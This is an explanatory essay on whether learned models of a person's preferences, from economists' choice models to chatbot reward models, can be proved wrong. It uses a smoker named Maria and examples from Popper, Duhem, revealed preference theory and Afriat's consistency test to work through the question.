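# Can a learned model of what a person wants be proved wrong?

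## What a learned model of preferences claims

A preference model is a rule, fitted to data, that assigns values to options for some person or group. Economists build such models to predict which car a household will buy and whether a tax change would leave that household better off. Shops and streaming services use them to decide what to show next, and AI developers use them to train chatbots to give answers that people like. All of these users treat the fitted values as what the person wants. Whether the values can be proved wrong depends first on what they are meant to describe.

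### Preferences, utilities and choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning it belongs to someone and ranks one thing against another. Liking tea more than coffee is a preference, but simply liking tea is not.

A utility function turns these comparisons into numbers, with a higher number for whatever the person prefers. If crisps get 2 and fruit gets 1, the numbers show only that the person prefers crisps, and 200 and 1 would show the same thing. The function can exist only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that the person either ranks any two options or is indifferent between them. Transitive means that someone who prefers crisps to fruit and fruit to nuts also prefers crisps to nuts. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles to give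 meaning to the size of the gaps between the numbers. If a person is indifferent between fruit for certain and a coin flip between crisps and nothing, the utility of fruit is halfway between the utility of crisps and the utility of nothing. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, researchers call the scoring a reward function.

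Nobody observes a utility directly. An observer sees behaviour, and needs a choice model, an assumption about how utility leads to choices, to get from one to the other. The simplest choice model is that people always take the option with the highest utility. Real people vary from one occasion to the next, so most fitted models predict probabilities instead, usually with the logistic choice rule:

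P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(uA − uB)))

Here uA and uB are the utilities of the two options, exp is the exponential function, and b is a positive number that sets how strongly choices depend on the difference in utility. If the utilities are equal, each option has a probability of one half. As the difference grows, the probability of choosing the better option approaches 1, and it does so faster when b is larger. Statisticians call this rule the Bradley–Terry model, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Ernst Zermelo's work of 1929. Daniel McFadden, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on such models, recalls in Access Magazine that he built his own version on ideas from Thurstone, Marschak and Luce.

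One explanation for why choices look random is that the person always picks the best option, but the observer cannot see everything that bears on the decision. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this explanation to the economists' tradition. Another is that people make mistakes. The formula is the same either way, which is a problem for anyone who wants to serve the person, because they should respect a choice made for an unseen reason but correct a mistake.

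Suppose a person who can have crisps or fruit takes crisps 7 times in 10. The odds are 7 to 3, so the rule gives b(uA − uB) = ln(7/3), about 0.85, with crisps as A. The data determine this product, but not b or the utility gap separately. The gap is 0.85 if b = 1 and 0.42 if b = 2, and the predictions are identical. Adding 10 to both utilities also leaves the predictions unchanged, because only the difference enters the formula. Modellers therefore set the scale and zero point by convention. Fang and colleagues describe fixing one option's utility at zero or making all the utilities sum to zero, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists a scale of one among the assumptions behind the usual formula for scoring AI outputs. The number in "crisps have a utility of 0.85" thus depends partly on these conventions.

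### Where the data come from

The oldest approach infers preferences from choices. An economist might write a car's utility as a weighted sum of its price, size and fuel economy, then find the weights that make the observed purchases most probable. Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so past data alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car buyers' preferences and then simulated other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could raise total revenue from cars, cut carbon dioxide emissions and make most citizens better off.

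Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, such as the routes that drivers take. Each turn on a route changes the options at the next, so the modeller has to assume that drivers look ahead. The modeller proposes a reward function, computes how someone pursuing it would behave, compares that with the recorded behaviour, and revises it. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a 2024 model by Barnes and colleagues, which has 360 million parameters and was fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

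Chatbot developers mostly work from pairwise comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A neural network, called the reward model, learns to score each answer so that the logistic rule reproduces these marks. It can then score answers that nobody has compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is ordinary logistic regression on differences in reward, and warns against reading the formula as a finding that human values are single numbers.

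A newer method needs no statistical fitting. Someone gives a language model a written description of a person, such as an interview or the person's own account of their tastes, and asks it to answer as that person would. Researchers call the result a digital twin. It contains no explicit utility function. To get one, a researcher has to ask the twin to choose between many pairs of options and fit the logistic rule to its answers. The language model gets from the description to a choice using patterns it picked up in training, so critics have no written assumption to inspect.

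### What it would take to prove a model wrong

The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it must rule out at least one observation that someone could make. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts his best-known example of a theory that fails this test, psychoanalysis. One man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another dives in to save the child. A Freudian can explain the first act by repression and the second by sublimation, so neither could have counted as evidence against Freud's theory.

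Loose talk of utility fails that standard because it fits any choice. If the person took crisps, crisps had the higher utility, and if the person took fruit, fruit did. The crisps model above does somewhat better because it assigns probabilities. It gives about one chance in 7,000 that the person will take fruit nine or more times in the next ten choices. A rule stated in probabilities never strictly rules out a run of choices, so the tester has to decide beforehand how improbable a result must be to count as a failure. Even if the model fails, the logistic rule itself survives, since a modeller can refit the gap to the new frequency. With only one pair of snacks, some gap will match any frequency except always or never.

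With a third snack, the person's choices can contradict the rule. Suppose the person takes chocolate over crisps 6 times in 10, at odds of 3 to 2. Utility gaps add up, so the odds multiply. Combined with the 7/3 odds of crisps over fruit, this gives 7/3 × 3/2 = 3.5, and the person should take chocolate over fruit about 78 per cent of the time. If the person reliably takes fruit instead, no three utilities and no value of b will reproduce the data. The room for failure grows with the number of options. By Fang and colleagues' count, n options have n(n−1)/2 pairwise probabilities, but the rule has only n−1 free numbers to match them, so with ten snacks it must match 45 probabilities using nine free numbers.

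A failed prediction does not show which of the assumptions behind it was false. The French physicist Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. Newton's theory of light as a stream of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem concluded that at least one assumption behind the prediction was false, but the experiment could not show which. W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains. Testing a preference model likewise tests the utilities and the choice model together, along with less obvious assumptions, such as that the person knew what was on offer and that their tastes did not change between the fitting and the test.

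A wrong forecast can be blamed on the utilities when the error is in the choice model. In an old puzzle, a commuter drives to work half the time and takes a blue bus the other half, so the logistic rule gives car and bus equal utility. The city then adds a red bus, identical except for its colour. With three options, the rule still makes each option's chance proportional to exp(bu), so it predicts that the commuter will now drive only a third of the time. But someone who does not care about the colour of buses will presumably still drive half the time. The utilities are right, because this commuter does value the car and each bus equally, so the wrong forecast comes from the choice model.

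When a joint test fails, more evidence can help show whether the theory or one of the other assumptions was wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's mechanics and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. They also tried to explain Mercury's orbit with an extra planet, but failed. Popper accepted this kind of defence if it led to new predictions that could also fail. "The person was tired" could excuse any result, so it is a fair defence of the crisps model only if it comes with such a prediction, for example that the same person, rested, will go back to 7 in 10.

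Identification is a separate problem that arises even when every forecast is correct. A utility function is identified if no rival fits all possible observations of the stated kind equally well. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. That rules out six oranges, but one orange with eight apples fits as well as two oranges with six apples. The data likewise leave open the split between b and the utility gap, and observing more snack choices will not settle it. Rawat and Rust treat this as a foundational problem for both economics and machine learning, and proofs about what behaviour can reveal show that it goes well beyond a choice of scale. The ambiguity often does no harm, since both versions of the crisps model would stock a vending machine identically. It matters when somebody uses the size of the gap,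 for example to weigh this person's loss against another person's gain.

### Three claims in one sentence

"The AI knows what you want" can mean that the system predicts your choices, that some utility function describes them, or that the utility function the system learned is yours. People easily confuse these meanings, but each needs a different test.

The claim that a model predicts a person's choices is the easiest to check. The tester sets some choices aside, fits the model to the rest and measures held-out accuracy, the share of the reserved choices that the model predicts correctly. The model need not use a utility function to do this. Rawat and Rust contrast inverse reinforcement learning with imitation learning, which copies a person's responses to situations without assuming that they serve any goal. A program that has recorded a person choosing crisps on weekdays and fruit at weekends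 may predict every choice correctly without containing any explanation for them.

A utility function can describe a person's choices only if those choices are consistent with one another. Suppose someone always chooses crisps over fruit, fruit over nuts, and nuts over crisps. A three-line table predicts these choices perfectly, but no utility function fits them, because crisps would need both a higher and a lower value than nuts. A tester can look for such inconsistencies without predicting anything.

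Suppose a woman chooses crisps over fruit every day because she wrongly believes the fruit contains something she is allergic to. Her choices are predictable and consistent, and a utility function that ranks crisps highest fits them all, but she would still rather have fruit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in setting out the case against equating preference with choice, notes that many decisions depend on what people believe an option will bring about as well as on how they value the result. Telling her the truth about the fruit or asking her what she would rather have might expose the model's mistake, but more records of the same lunches would not. Philosophers disagree about what makes a utility function hers, and on the strictest behaviourist view there is nothing behind the pattern of her choices for the model to get wrong.

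The difference matters in the Danish car study. Its revenue forecast depends only on households buying as the model predicts, but its conclusion that most citizens would be better off depends on the fitted utilities being the citizens' actual utilities.

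## What such a model could be right or wrong about

Philosophers and economists give several accounts of what makes a utility function a person's own, and each implies that different evidence could show a model to be wrong.

Suppose Maria smokes ten cigarettes a day and has said for years that she wants to quit. A supermarket fits a model to her purchases, and it ranks smoking above not smoking. A health insurer builds a digital twin from an interview with her, and the twin ranks having quit above smoking. The purchase model matches what she does and the interview model matches what she says, but it seems that one of them must be wrong about her preferences.

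### A summary of choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to remove utility from economics, when most economists thought nobody could measure it. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes how the project ended up giving economists tools for building utility functions from records of choices. Many economists also came to hold that a preference is only a pattern in what someone chooses, a position philosophers call behaviourism. On this view, "Maria prefers smoking" is short for "Maria smokes when she could do otherwise".

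For a behaviourist, a model of what a person wants is wrong only if it mispredicts the person's choices. Milton Friedman defended this way of judging theories in 1953. His example was an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he had worked out the angles with formulas. Friedman thought it didn't matter that the player had never seen the formulas, so long as they predicted his shots. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 model of "rational addiction" takes a similar approach. In it, smokers plan ahead, and they keep smoking because past cigarettes raise the value of the next one. Few people would recognise Maria in that description, but the model could still be proved wrong, because it predicts that smokers will cut down as soon as a government announces a future tax rise, before the price goes up.

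Judged this way, the purchase model does well, and Maria's remarks to her friends do not count against it. But she might also pay for a course to help her stop, or give a friend £200 to keep if she smokes before the summer. A single utility for smoking will not fit both her buying cigarettes and her putting up the £200. The modeller would need one value for a cigarette tonight and another for still being a smoker next year.

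*Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma, 2021) makes the best recent case for behaviourism, the view that preferences are patterns of choice. People choose out of habit, impulse or duty, and sometimes after long calculation. Psychologists disagree about how people make these choices, and economists have applied the same theory of choice to rats and pigeons. On the behaviourist view, an economist can study all these choosers without first settling what goes on inside them.

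Critics reply that a chooser's false beliefs can make even the predictions wrong. In an example of Thoma's that Beck retells, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. Anyone who records that Sam prefers wasabi will predict his next meal badly. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that the modeller should describe the options as the chooser sees them, so that Sam chose avocado, but argues that a preference can still be a pattern of choice among options described in that way. This preserves the definition, but the modeller now has to find out what Sam believed, which a till receipt will not show.

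A second complaint is that if preferring to smoke just is smoking, then "she smokes because she prefers to" explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that this objection relies on a view of explanation that behaviourists should reject. They can explain choices by unifying many of them under one pattern, without naming a cause.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman compared Friedman's standard to buying a used car after a test drive without looking under the bonnet. The drive shows how the car runs today, but inspecting the engine helps the buyer judge how it will run on roads the drive did not cover. A new treatment for craving would likewise put the purchase model in conditions where it had not been tested. Two women with identical receipts, one content to smoke and the other desperate to stop, would probably respond to the treatment very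 differently.

### A state of mind

*Private and Public Preferences* gives an example of how little a choice can reveal. A man who joins a riot against the government shows, trivially, that he would rather riot than not, but he may not want a new government. He may have joined only because he thought it dangerous to stay out of it. Mentalists hold that a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause choices, so for them the man's preference about the government is a separate fact from his choice to riot, which may or may not reflect it.

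Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that economists overstate how hard it is to ask people what they want and understate how hard it is to infer it from their choices. In one of his later examples, a dinner guest is offered a large, a medium and a small apple, and politely takes the medium one. If the large apple is already gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, because the guest picks medium over small in the first case and small over medium in the second. The guest may have complicated preferences about apples in particular company, or may like big apples but follow a rule against taking the biggest. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that there is a fact about which explanation is correct, even if both fit every choice on record. The two explanations attribute different thoughts to the guest, so an honest guest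 would answer questions differently depending on which was true. They may also lead to different predictions about situations nobody has observed yet.

Dietrich and List argue that economists should treat preferences as physicists treat electrons. Scientists normally accept that the things their best theories refer to exist, unless they have reason to doubt those theories. The best theories of choice refer to preferences and beliefs, and economists have no special reason to treat these differently. Even if choices are the only evidence of preferences, it doesn't follow that preferences are only choices. Similarly, palaeobiologists work from fossils, but their theories are about how life evolved.

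In Hausman's version of mentalism, which is the most exact, Jill prefers x to y if she ranks x above y after considering everything she thinks is relevant to how much she values them. By this definition, the purchase model could predict every packet Maria buys and still be wrong about what she prefers. She may rank smoking above quitting after weighing the pleasure against her lungs and her money, or she may rank quitting higher and smoke out of craving or without noticing. Asking for her reasons would help distinguish these cases, and so would watching whether she reaches for the packet when she is distracted. Her beliefs also matter, because if she thinks she is bound to fail, never having tried to quit is weak evidence of whether she wants to.

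Thoma objects that the preferences in economists' formulas are far too specific to be anybody's state of mind. Suppose a woman drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants steady nerves. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, the modeller needs options like "coffee on a day without an important meeting". A full description would also have to mention whether she is running late and whether there is enough coffee left for her flatmate. She likes coffee and wants to stay calm, but she has probably never formed an attitude to anything so detailed. Hausman replies that her choices are no more detailed than her desires, since all she did was drink coffee one day and tea the next. Both camps simplify when they treat preferences as independent of context. This is a good reply, but it implies that nobody has in mind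 the complete ranking that a utility function describes, so a mentalist can only expect such a model to be roughly right.

Beck adds that mentalists can ignore the inner workings too. Functionalists, for example, define a preference by its role in producing choices, whatever brain mechanism fills that role. Francesco Guala takes a position between the camps. He treats preferences as dispositions, like a glass's disposition to break if dropped, and holds that they depend on beliefs. That suggests an experiment. If a model represents Maria as wanting to quit, it implies that convincing her a treatment works will make her more likely to take it.

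### The best interpretation of a life

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), the philosopher David Lewis asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a person could work out what that person believes and wants. The interpreter cannot work out the beliefs before the desires, because every action reflects both. Donald Davidson, who worked on a similar problem, argued that an interpreter has to be charitable and assume that the person is mostly coherent and right about the world. Without that assumption, any action could express any desire, given a strange enough belief. Lewis thought the constraints on interpretation came from common sense. In a passage that Thoma quotes, he described decision theory as working out the consequences of "well-chosen platitudes about belief, desire, preference and choice".

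People predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Daniel Dennett held that having beliefs and desires consists in being reliably predictable in this way, and that a desire need not correspond to a separate item in the head. This explains how people can know what others want without seeing inside them. It also allows for lies and lapses, since no single act has to reveal what a person wants.

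Interpretationists would say the supermarket has looked at too little of Maria's life. Suppose she throws away half-full packets, hides her smoking from her daughter, and has twice used nicotine patches and relapsed in a bad week at work. "She wants to quit and is addicted" makes sense of all this, while "she likes smoking and pretends otherwise" does not. But if she mentions quitting only when her doctor or her mother brings it up, and then changes the subject, the second reading is better. A critic can refute either reading only by offering a rival that makes better sense of the whole record, so a single failed prediction is not enough.

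A charitable interpreter may credit people who really are muddled with tidier preferences than they have. Charity is sensible when Dietrich and List appeal to it in refusing to call the polite guest irrational, because good manners explain the guest's choices among the apples. Two interpretations might also fit a whole life equally well. Davidson compared such ties to measuring the same temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. The comparison suits the arbitrary scale of a utility function, but not a tie between "Maria wants to quit" and "Maria does not want to quit", because that difference would matter a great deal to anyone trying to help her. Dennett accepted that in a real tie no deeper fact would settle the question, in which case neither model of Maria would be mistaken.

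### What a person would want on reflection

The woman who avoids fruit because she is wrong about what is in it seems to really want the fruit, even though she doesn't choose it. Many economists generalise from cases like hers. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein count a decision as bad if the person would have decided differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control. On this view, a person's true preferences are the ones that would guide their decisions under those conditions. A planner can then correct people's mistakes while still deferring to their own judgement of what is good for them.

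Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, examine how economists try to recover such preferences. For example, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose fitting a model that allows for known quirks, such as giving too much weight to losses. They then set the parameters for those quirks to the values standard theory counts as unbiased, and use the corrected model to decide on the person's behalf. A tester can compare the fitted model with the person's choices, but the same comparison cannot confirm the corrected model, because it describes choices the person does not make.

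Infante and colleagues' main objection is that there may be no underlying preference to recover. They imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe but has perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. He knows how each food would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but these facts may not settle which is better, all things considered. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. So removing all of Joe's limitations need not uncover a fixed preference between cake and fruit. If a rational person must have one, SuperReasoner can make one up, but it would be odd to say that Joe had it all along. According to Infante and colleagues, economists who assume otherwise picture a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, which no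 known psychology supports.

Leonard Savage, who helped to found the modern theory of rational choice, once made two choices that together violated his own theory. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. He then pictured each gamble as a draw from 100 tickets. In both choices, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took, and the other 11 gave him a choice between $500,000 for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. Savage decided that he preferred the certain money, changed his second answer, and said that he had corrected an error. He could have restored consistency by changing his first answer instead, and Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that the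 change he made was the one correct solution.

The critics accept that some choices are clear mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. They also say that models with two competing selves are perhaps reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit, which makes Maria a better candidate for purification than Joe. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification more broadly by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Beck argues that purification needs only the structural kind, and so does not need an inner agent who reasons perfectly. But attitudes can often fit together in more than one way. Maria would be equally coherent whether she gave up cigarettes or gave up wanting to quit.

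Maria already knows that smoking is dangerous, so more information is unlikely to change much. Self-control is the harder part, but a drug that removed her craving for three months would allow a partial test. The interview model implies that she would take it and stay off cigarettes afterwards. If she calmly started again because she missed smoking, that would count heavily against the claim that on reflection she wants to quit. Unless a defender of that claim says in advance how much reflection is enough, they can always object that she needed more, because nobody ever has complete information and perfect self-control.

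Infante and colleagues suggest that economists could claim only to regularise people's choices, which means adjusting inconsistent choices to fit a convenient model. A geographer might do something similar by giving someone with two homes a single address. A regularised model can be useful or useless, but it cannot be wrong about a hidden preference because it is not meant to describe one.

### An answer made up when asked

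Infante and colleagues also describe a coffee mug experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Some students stated how much money they would take instead of a mug. Others received a mug first and stated the price at which they would sell it back. Both groups would end up with either a mug or money, but the median value was $3.12 for the first group and $7.12 for the second. It is hard to say which figure is the mistake.

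Perhaps neither is. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes the view that people often construct their preferences when asked, instead of just reporting them. If the students had already had a value for the mug in mind, two equivalent ways of asking should have produced the same number. Constructed preferences can also be short-lived. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted as they reached a decision, and that these shifts had faded a week later, and in one experiment within 15 minutes.

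On this account, a model that values the mug at $5 is wrong for everyone, because no single value exists. A model can still be right about how answers depend on the question, and one that predicted both $3.12 and $7.12 would be right about these students. Suppose Maria tells her doctor she wants to quit smoking, and an hour later tells her colleagues outside the office that she enjoys it and has no plans to stop. She may be sincere both times. The insurer's interview is then one more setting, and the twin has learned what she says to insurers.

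People do not make up every preference on the spot. Nobody has to construct a preference for paying less for the same electricity, and the shifts that Simon et al. observed faded back to a baseline, which suggests that people had earlier preferences to return to. Slovic's claim is about what often happens, so constructionists can accept stable preferences where the evidence shows them. If Maria has given the same answer for ten years, both to people who want her to quit and to people who do not care, there is little reason to think that she invents it each time. The same answer given in the same clinic every year would be weaker evidence, since the setting could be producing it.

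### Values as the person pictures them

Any test of a preference model also needs a description of what the person is choosing between. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) defines a value as an outcome paired with how the person would judge it if they encountered it. Under this definition, people can value things they have never thought about, but it leaves open what someone has to notice to have encountered an outcome.

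John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* begins with an AI that shows a person snapshots of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. The person does not notice it in the snapshots, and so ranks that world about equal to one where it never happens, although they would much rather live in the world without it. A model could fit such rankings perfectly and still miss something the person cares about enormously.

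Wentworth's explanation is that people's values apply to the world as they conceive it, including parts they never observe. Statisticians call such unobserved quantities latent variables. In another of his examples, someone pays to have their name engraved on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. They would be unhappy if a technician had left it off, but they may never find out. Their satisfaction looks the same either way, so it cannot show whether they got what they wanted. Some things people care about, such as the peace of an ancestor's ghost, may not exist, and then an AI has nothing in the world to match to the person's idea.

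The same difficulty arises if Maria switches to vaping. The supermarket's records show that she has stopped buying cigarettes, but whether she has quit depends on whether she meant to stop inhaling smoke or to stop needing nicotine. Neither her receipts nor her statement that she wants to quit shows which she meant.

She may not have decided. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, argues that people have many partial models, each containing clear preferences about familiar situations, rather than a complete reward function that an AI could ask them for. Any overall reward function has to come from combining these models. In his example, an AI asks a man what he really wants, and the man says money and confirms it when asked if he is sure. An AI that assumes he knows his own reward function will then pursue only money, while one that expects partial models will ask how he would feel about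 being rich if he could buy nothing and everyone despised him. In Maria's case the useful question is about vaping, and she may have to work out her answer when she hears it.

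## Testing whether choices fit any utility function

A tester can check whether Maria's choices are consistent without settling whether a preference is a pattern of choice, a state of mind or an answer she makes up when asked. If no utility function fits her choices, any model that gives her a single, fixed one must be wrong about some of those choices. Some economists have argued, however, that no set of choices could fail this check.

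### Whether everyone maximises something

In 1981 Lawrence Boland argued that economists were wasting their time trying to refute the idea that people maximise. Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, quotes his version of it: "For all decision makers there is something they maximize". Nobody can confirm this, because nobody can check every decision maker. Boland thought that nobody could refute it either, because a critic would have to find someone who maximises nothing at all. A critic who showed that a woman does not maximise her income would still have to rule out her leisure, her reputation and everything else on an endless list.

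Mongin replied that a few choices can rule out the whole list at once. If the woman chooses crisps over fruit, fruit over nuts, and nuts over crisps, then crisps would have to give her more of whatever she is maximising than crisps do, which is impossible for anything on the list. Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, make the same point with the deliberately silly claim that everyone, as a baby, breathed in some air pollutant that makes all who breathe it at that age completely bald by 25. One 26-year-old with hair refutes this claim, even if the list of possible pollutants is endless.

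In 1983, Bruce Caldwell agreed with Boland's conclusion but gave different reasons. He argued that unless economists say what people maximise, they might as well say that people maximise "glitch" when nobody knows what glitch is. He added that if someone's choices contradicted each other, their tastes or information might have changed in between.

Dasgupta and colleagues answer that the tester doesn't need to know what the person is maximising. Anyone who maximises anything chooses as if from a single ranking, which cannot put crisps above fruit on Monday and fruit above crisps on Tuesday. Their hypothesis requires one ranking to cover every choice, so a change of taste refutes it rather than excusing the inconsistency. That is a sensible standard for a preference model, since a model that is right about last year's tastes may still be wrong about this year's.

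### Redescribing the options

Even so, Dasgupta and colleagues agree with Boland that observation cannot refute the claim, because whether two choices contradict each other depends on how the options are defined. Their main example adapts another of Amartya Sen's stories about a polite guest. At a party, the guest takes an apple from a bowl of several apples, oranges and pears. When the bowl holds several oranges but only one apple, he takes an orange. If the options are "an apple" and "an orange", he has chosen each over the other, and no utility function fits. But he may see the options in the second bowl as "an orange" and "the last apple, and a reputation for rudeness", in which case his choices are consistent.

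An observer may not know which features of a situation matter to the person. Someone who eats beef stew on cold days and rice salad on hot ones looks inconsistent to an observer who has the restaurant's receipts but doesn't know the weather. An observer can also miss a real contradiction. If a shopper chooses one brand of butter over margarine, and margarine over another brand of butter, her receipts show a consistent ranking of three products. But if she thinks of both brands simply as butter, she has contradicted herself. Any two occasions differ in endlessly many ways, so some description will always remove a contradiction, and others may create one. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that choices alone can neither refute nor confirm maximisation, unless the observer controls every feature that might matter and knows that they do.

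A person's actions in a game can also fail to fit a fixed ranking. Suppose a woman selling her house can hold out for the full price, accept a low offer, or keep the house. Buyers know she can keep it, so they don't bother with low offers, and she holds out and gets the full price. If a court then orders her to sell, buyers bid low and she accepts. Losing an option she had rejected has changed her choice between the other two, which no fixed ranking of the three actions allows. Her ranking of the results may still be stable, because she would always like more money. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that game theorists do not expect a player's moves to fit a ranking, since the outcome also depends on what other people do.

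Philosophers defend expected utility theory, which says that people rank gambles by their average utility, by redescribing the outcomes. In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, Schwarz lists several supposed counterexamples to the theory, including Mark Machina's example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them. The theory rules out this preference if the outcomes are only "the boy gets it" and "the girl gets it", but allows it if they also include whether the child won the treat fairly.

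If we redescribe every option to include everything about the occasion, no option ever comes up twice, so no choices can clash and the model predicts nothing about the next one. The explanation about manners is better because it does make a prediction, that the guest would take the last apple if he were alone in the kitchen.

The argument is also a much better defence of the claim that people maximise something than of any particular model. A fitted model comes with a list of options. The supermarket's model might give a packet of cigarettes the same value whether or not Maria's daughter is at home. If Maria's purchases contradict that, the model is wrong, and the supermarket can add the daughter only by making a new model.

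### Afriat's test

Economists usually run consistency tests on purchases, because prices show what else the buyer could have bought. These tests still require an assumption about tastes. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a utility function that gives every bundle of goods the same value fits any record of purchases, since someone indifferent between all bundles might buy any of them. Economists usually assume that people prefer more to less, which rules out such a function.

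Suppose crisps cost £1 a bag and fruit £2 a punnet, and a person buys 2 bags and 4 punnets. The next week crisps cost £2 and fruit £1, and the same person buys 4 bags and 2 punnets.

| | Cost of 2 crisps, 4 fruit | Cost of 4 crisps, 2 fruit | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 (crisps £1, fruit £2) | £10 | £8 | 2 crisps, 4 fruit |
| Week 2 (crisps £2, fruit £1) | £8 | £10 | 4 crisps, 2 fruit |

In week 1 the person could have bought the other bundle and had £2 left for more snacks. If they prefer more to less, they must therefore like the first bundle strictly better. By the same reasoning, their week 2 purchase means they like the second bundle strictly better. No utility function that assigns higher utility to more snacks can fit both purchases.

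The general rule covers longer chains. If p_t is the prices on occasion t and x_t is the bundle bought, then p_t·x_s is what bundle x_s would have cost at those prices. A purchase x_t is "revealed preferred" to x_s if p_t·x_t ≥ p_t·x_s, so the buyer could have afforded x_s instead. The preference is strict if x_s would have cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any chain in which each purchase is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

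People who maximise a utility function of this kind obey GARP, since otherwise some bundle would have to be better than itself. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that whenever a finite record of purchases obeys GARP, some utility function in which more is better fits all of it. GARP is therefore a complete test of whether such a function exists, and a record that passes it would pass any other correct test.

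Afriat's proof also shows how to build the function. Suppose the person had bought 4 crisps and 3 fruit in week 1, and 3 crisps and 4 fruit in week 2. Each week they spent £10, and the other week's bundle would have cost £11, so neither bundle is revealed preferred to the other and the record passes. One utility function that fits the record scores each bundle by its cost in pounds at week 1's prices or week 2's, whichever is lower. Both purchases score 10. Anything else the person could have bought for £10 in either week scores at most 10, because it costs no more than £10 at that week's prices.

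For longer records, the method is to find a number u_t and a positive weight λ_t for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t)

The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest of the values u_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t). In the snack example, every u is 10 and every λ is 1. A computer can find the u and λ values quickly, even for long records. Many other formulas would usually fit the same choices, and nobody supposes that shoppers have such a formula in their heads.

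The resulting function is also continuous and concave, which roughly means that it has no sudden jumps and that the person likes variety. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, conclude that ordinary purchases cannot test these properties. If any utility function in which more is better fits the record, so does a continuous and concave one.

A much bigger practical problem is that a tester rarely sees everything a person buys. Suppose the person whose snack purchases clashed also bought a £10 cinema ticket in week 2. At week 1 prices, the second week's snacks and ticket would have cost £18, but the person spent only £10 in week 1. The week 1 purchases therefore no longer show a preference over the week 2 purchases, and the contradiction is gone. *Afriat in the Lab* (Heufer and van Bruggen, 2016) discusses a theorem of Hal Varian's that covers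 the general case. If a tester cannot see how much the person bought of even one good, then for any record of the other purchases, some amounts of the unseen good would make the full record pass.

Grocery records do not show what else a shopper buys, so economists who test them assume that the shopper's trade-offs between foods do not depend on those other purchases. If the records fail the test, it may be only because this assumption is false. The supermarket has the same problem with Maria, since it does not see what she buys elsewhere.

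Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because prices and spending outside the record normally stay constant for the length of an experiment. Heufer and van Bruggen prove that GARP is again a complete test under those conditions. The experimenter offers a person a series of budgets at different prices, then carries out one randomly picked choice, so any of the choices could count. Complete records are rare outside the laboratory, but one came from a psychiatric ward in the 1970s, where long-term patients bought things with tokens.

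### How bad a violation is

A person fails GARP whether they violate it by a penny or by half their income, so most researchers also report Afriat's efficiency index, a number between 0 and 1. To calculate it, the tester cuts every budget by the same fraction when working out what the person could have afforded, and finds the smallest cut that removes every contradiction.

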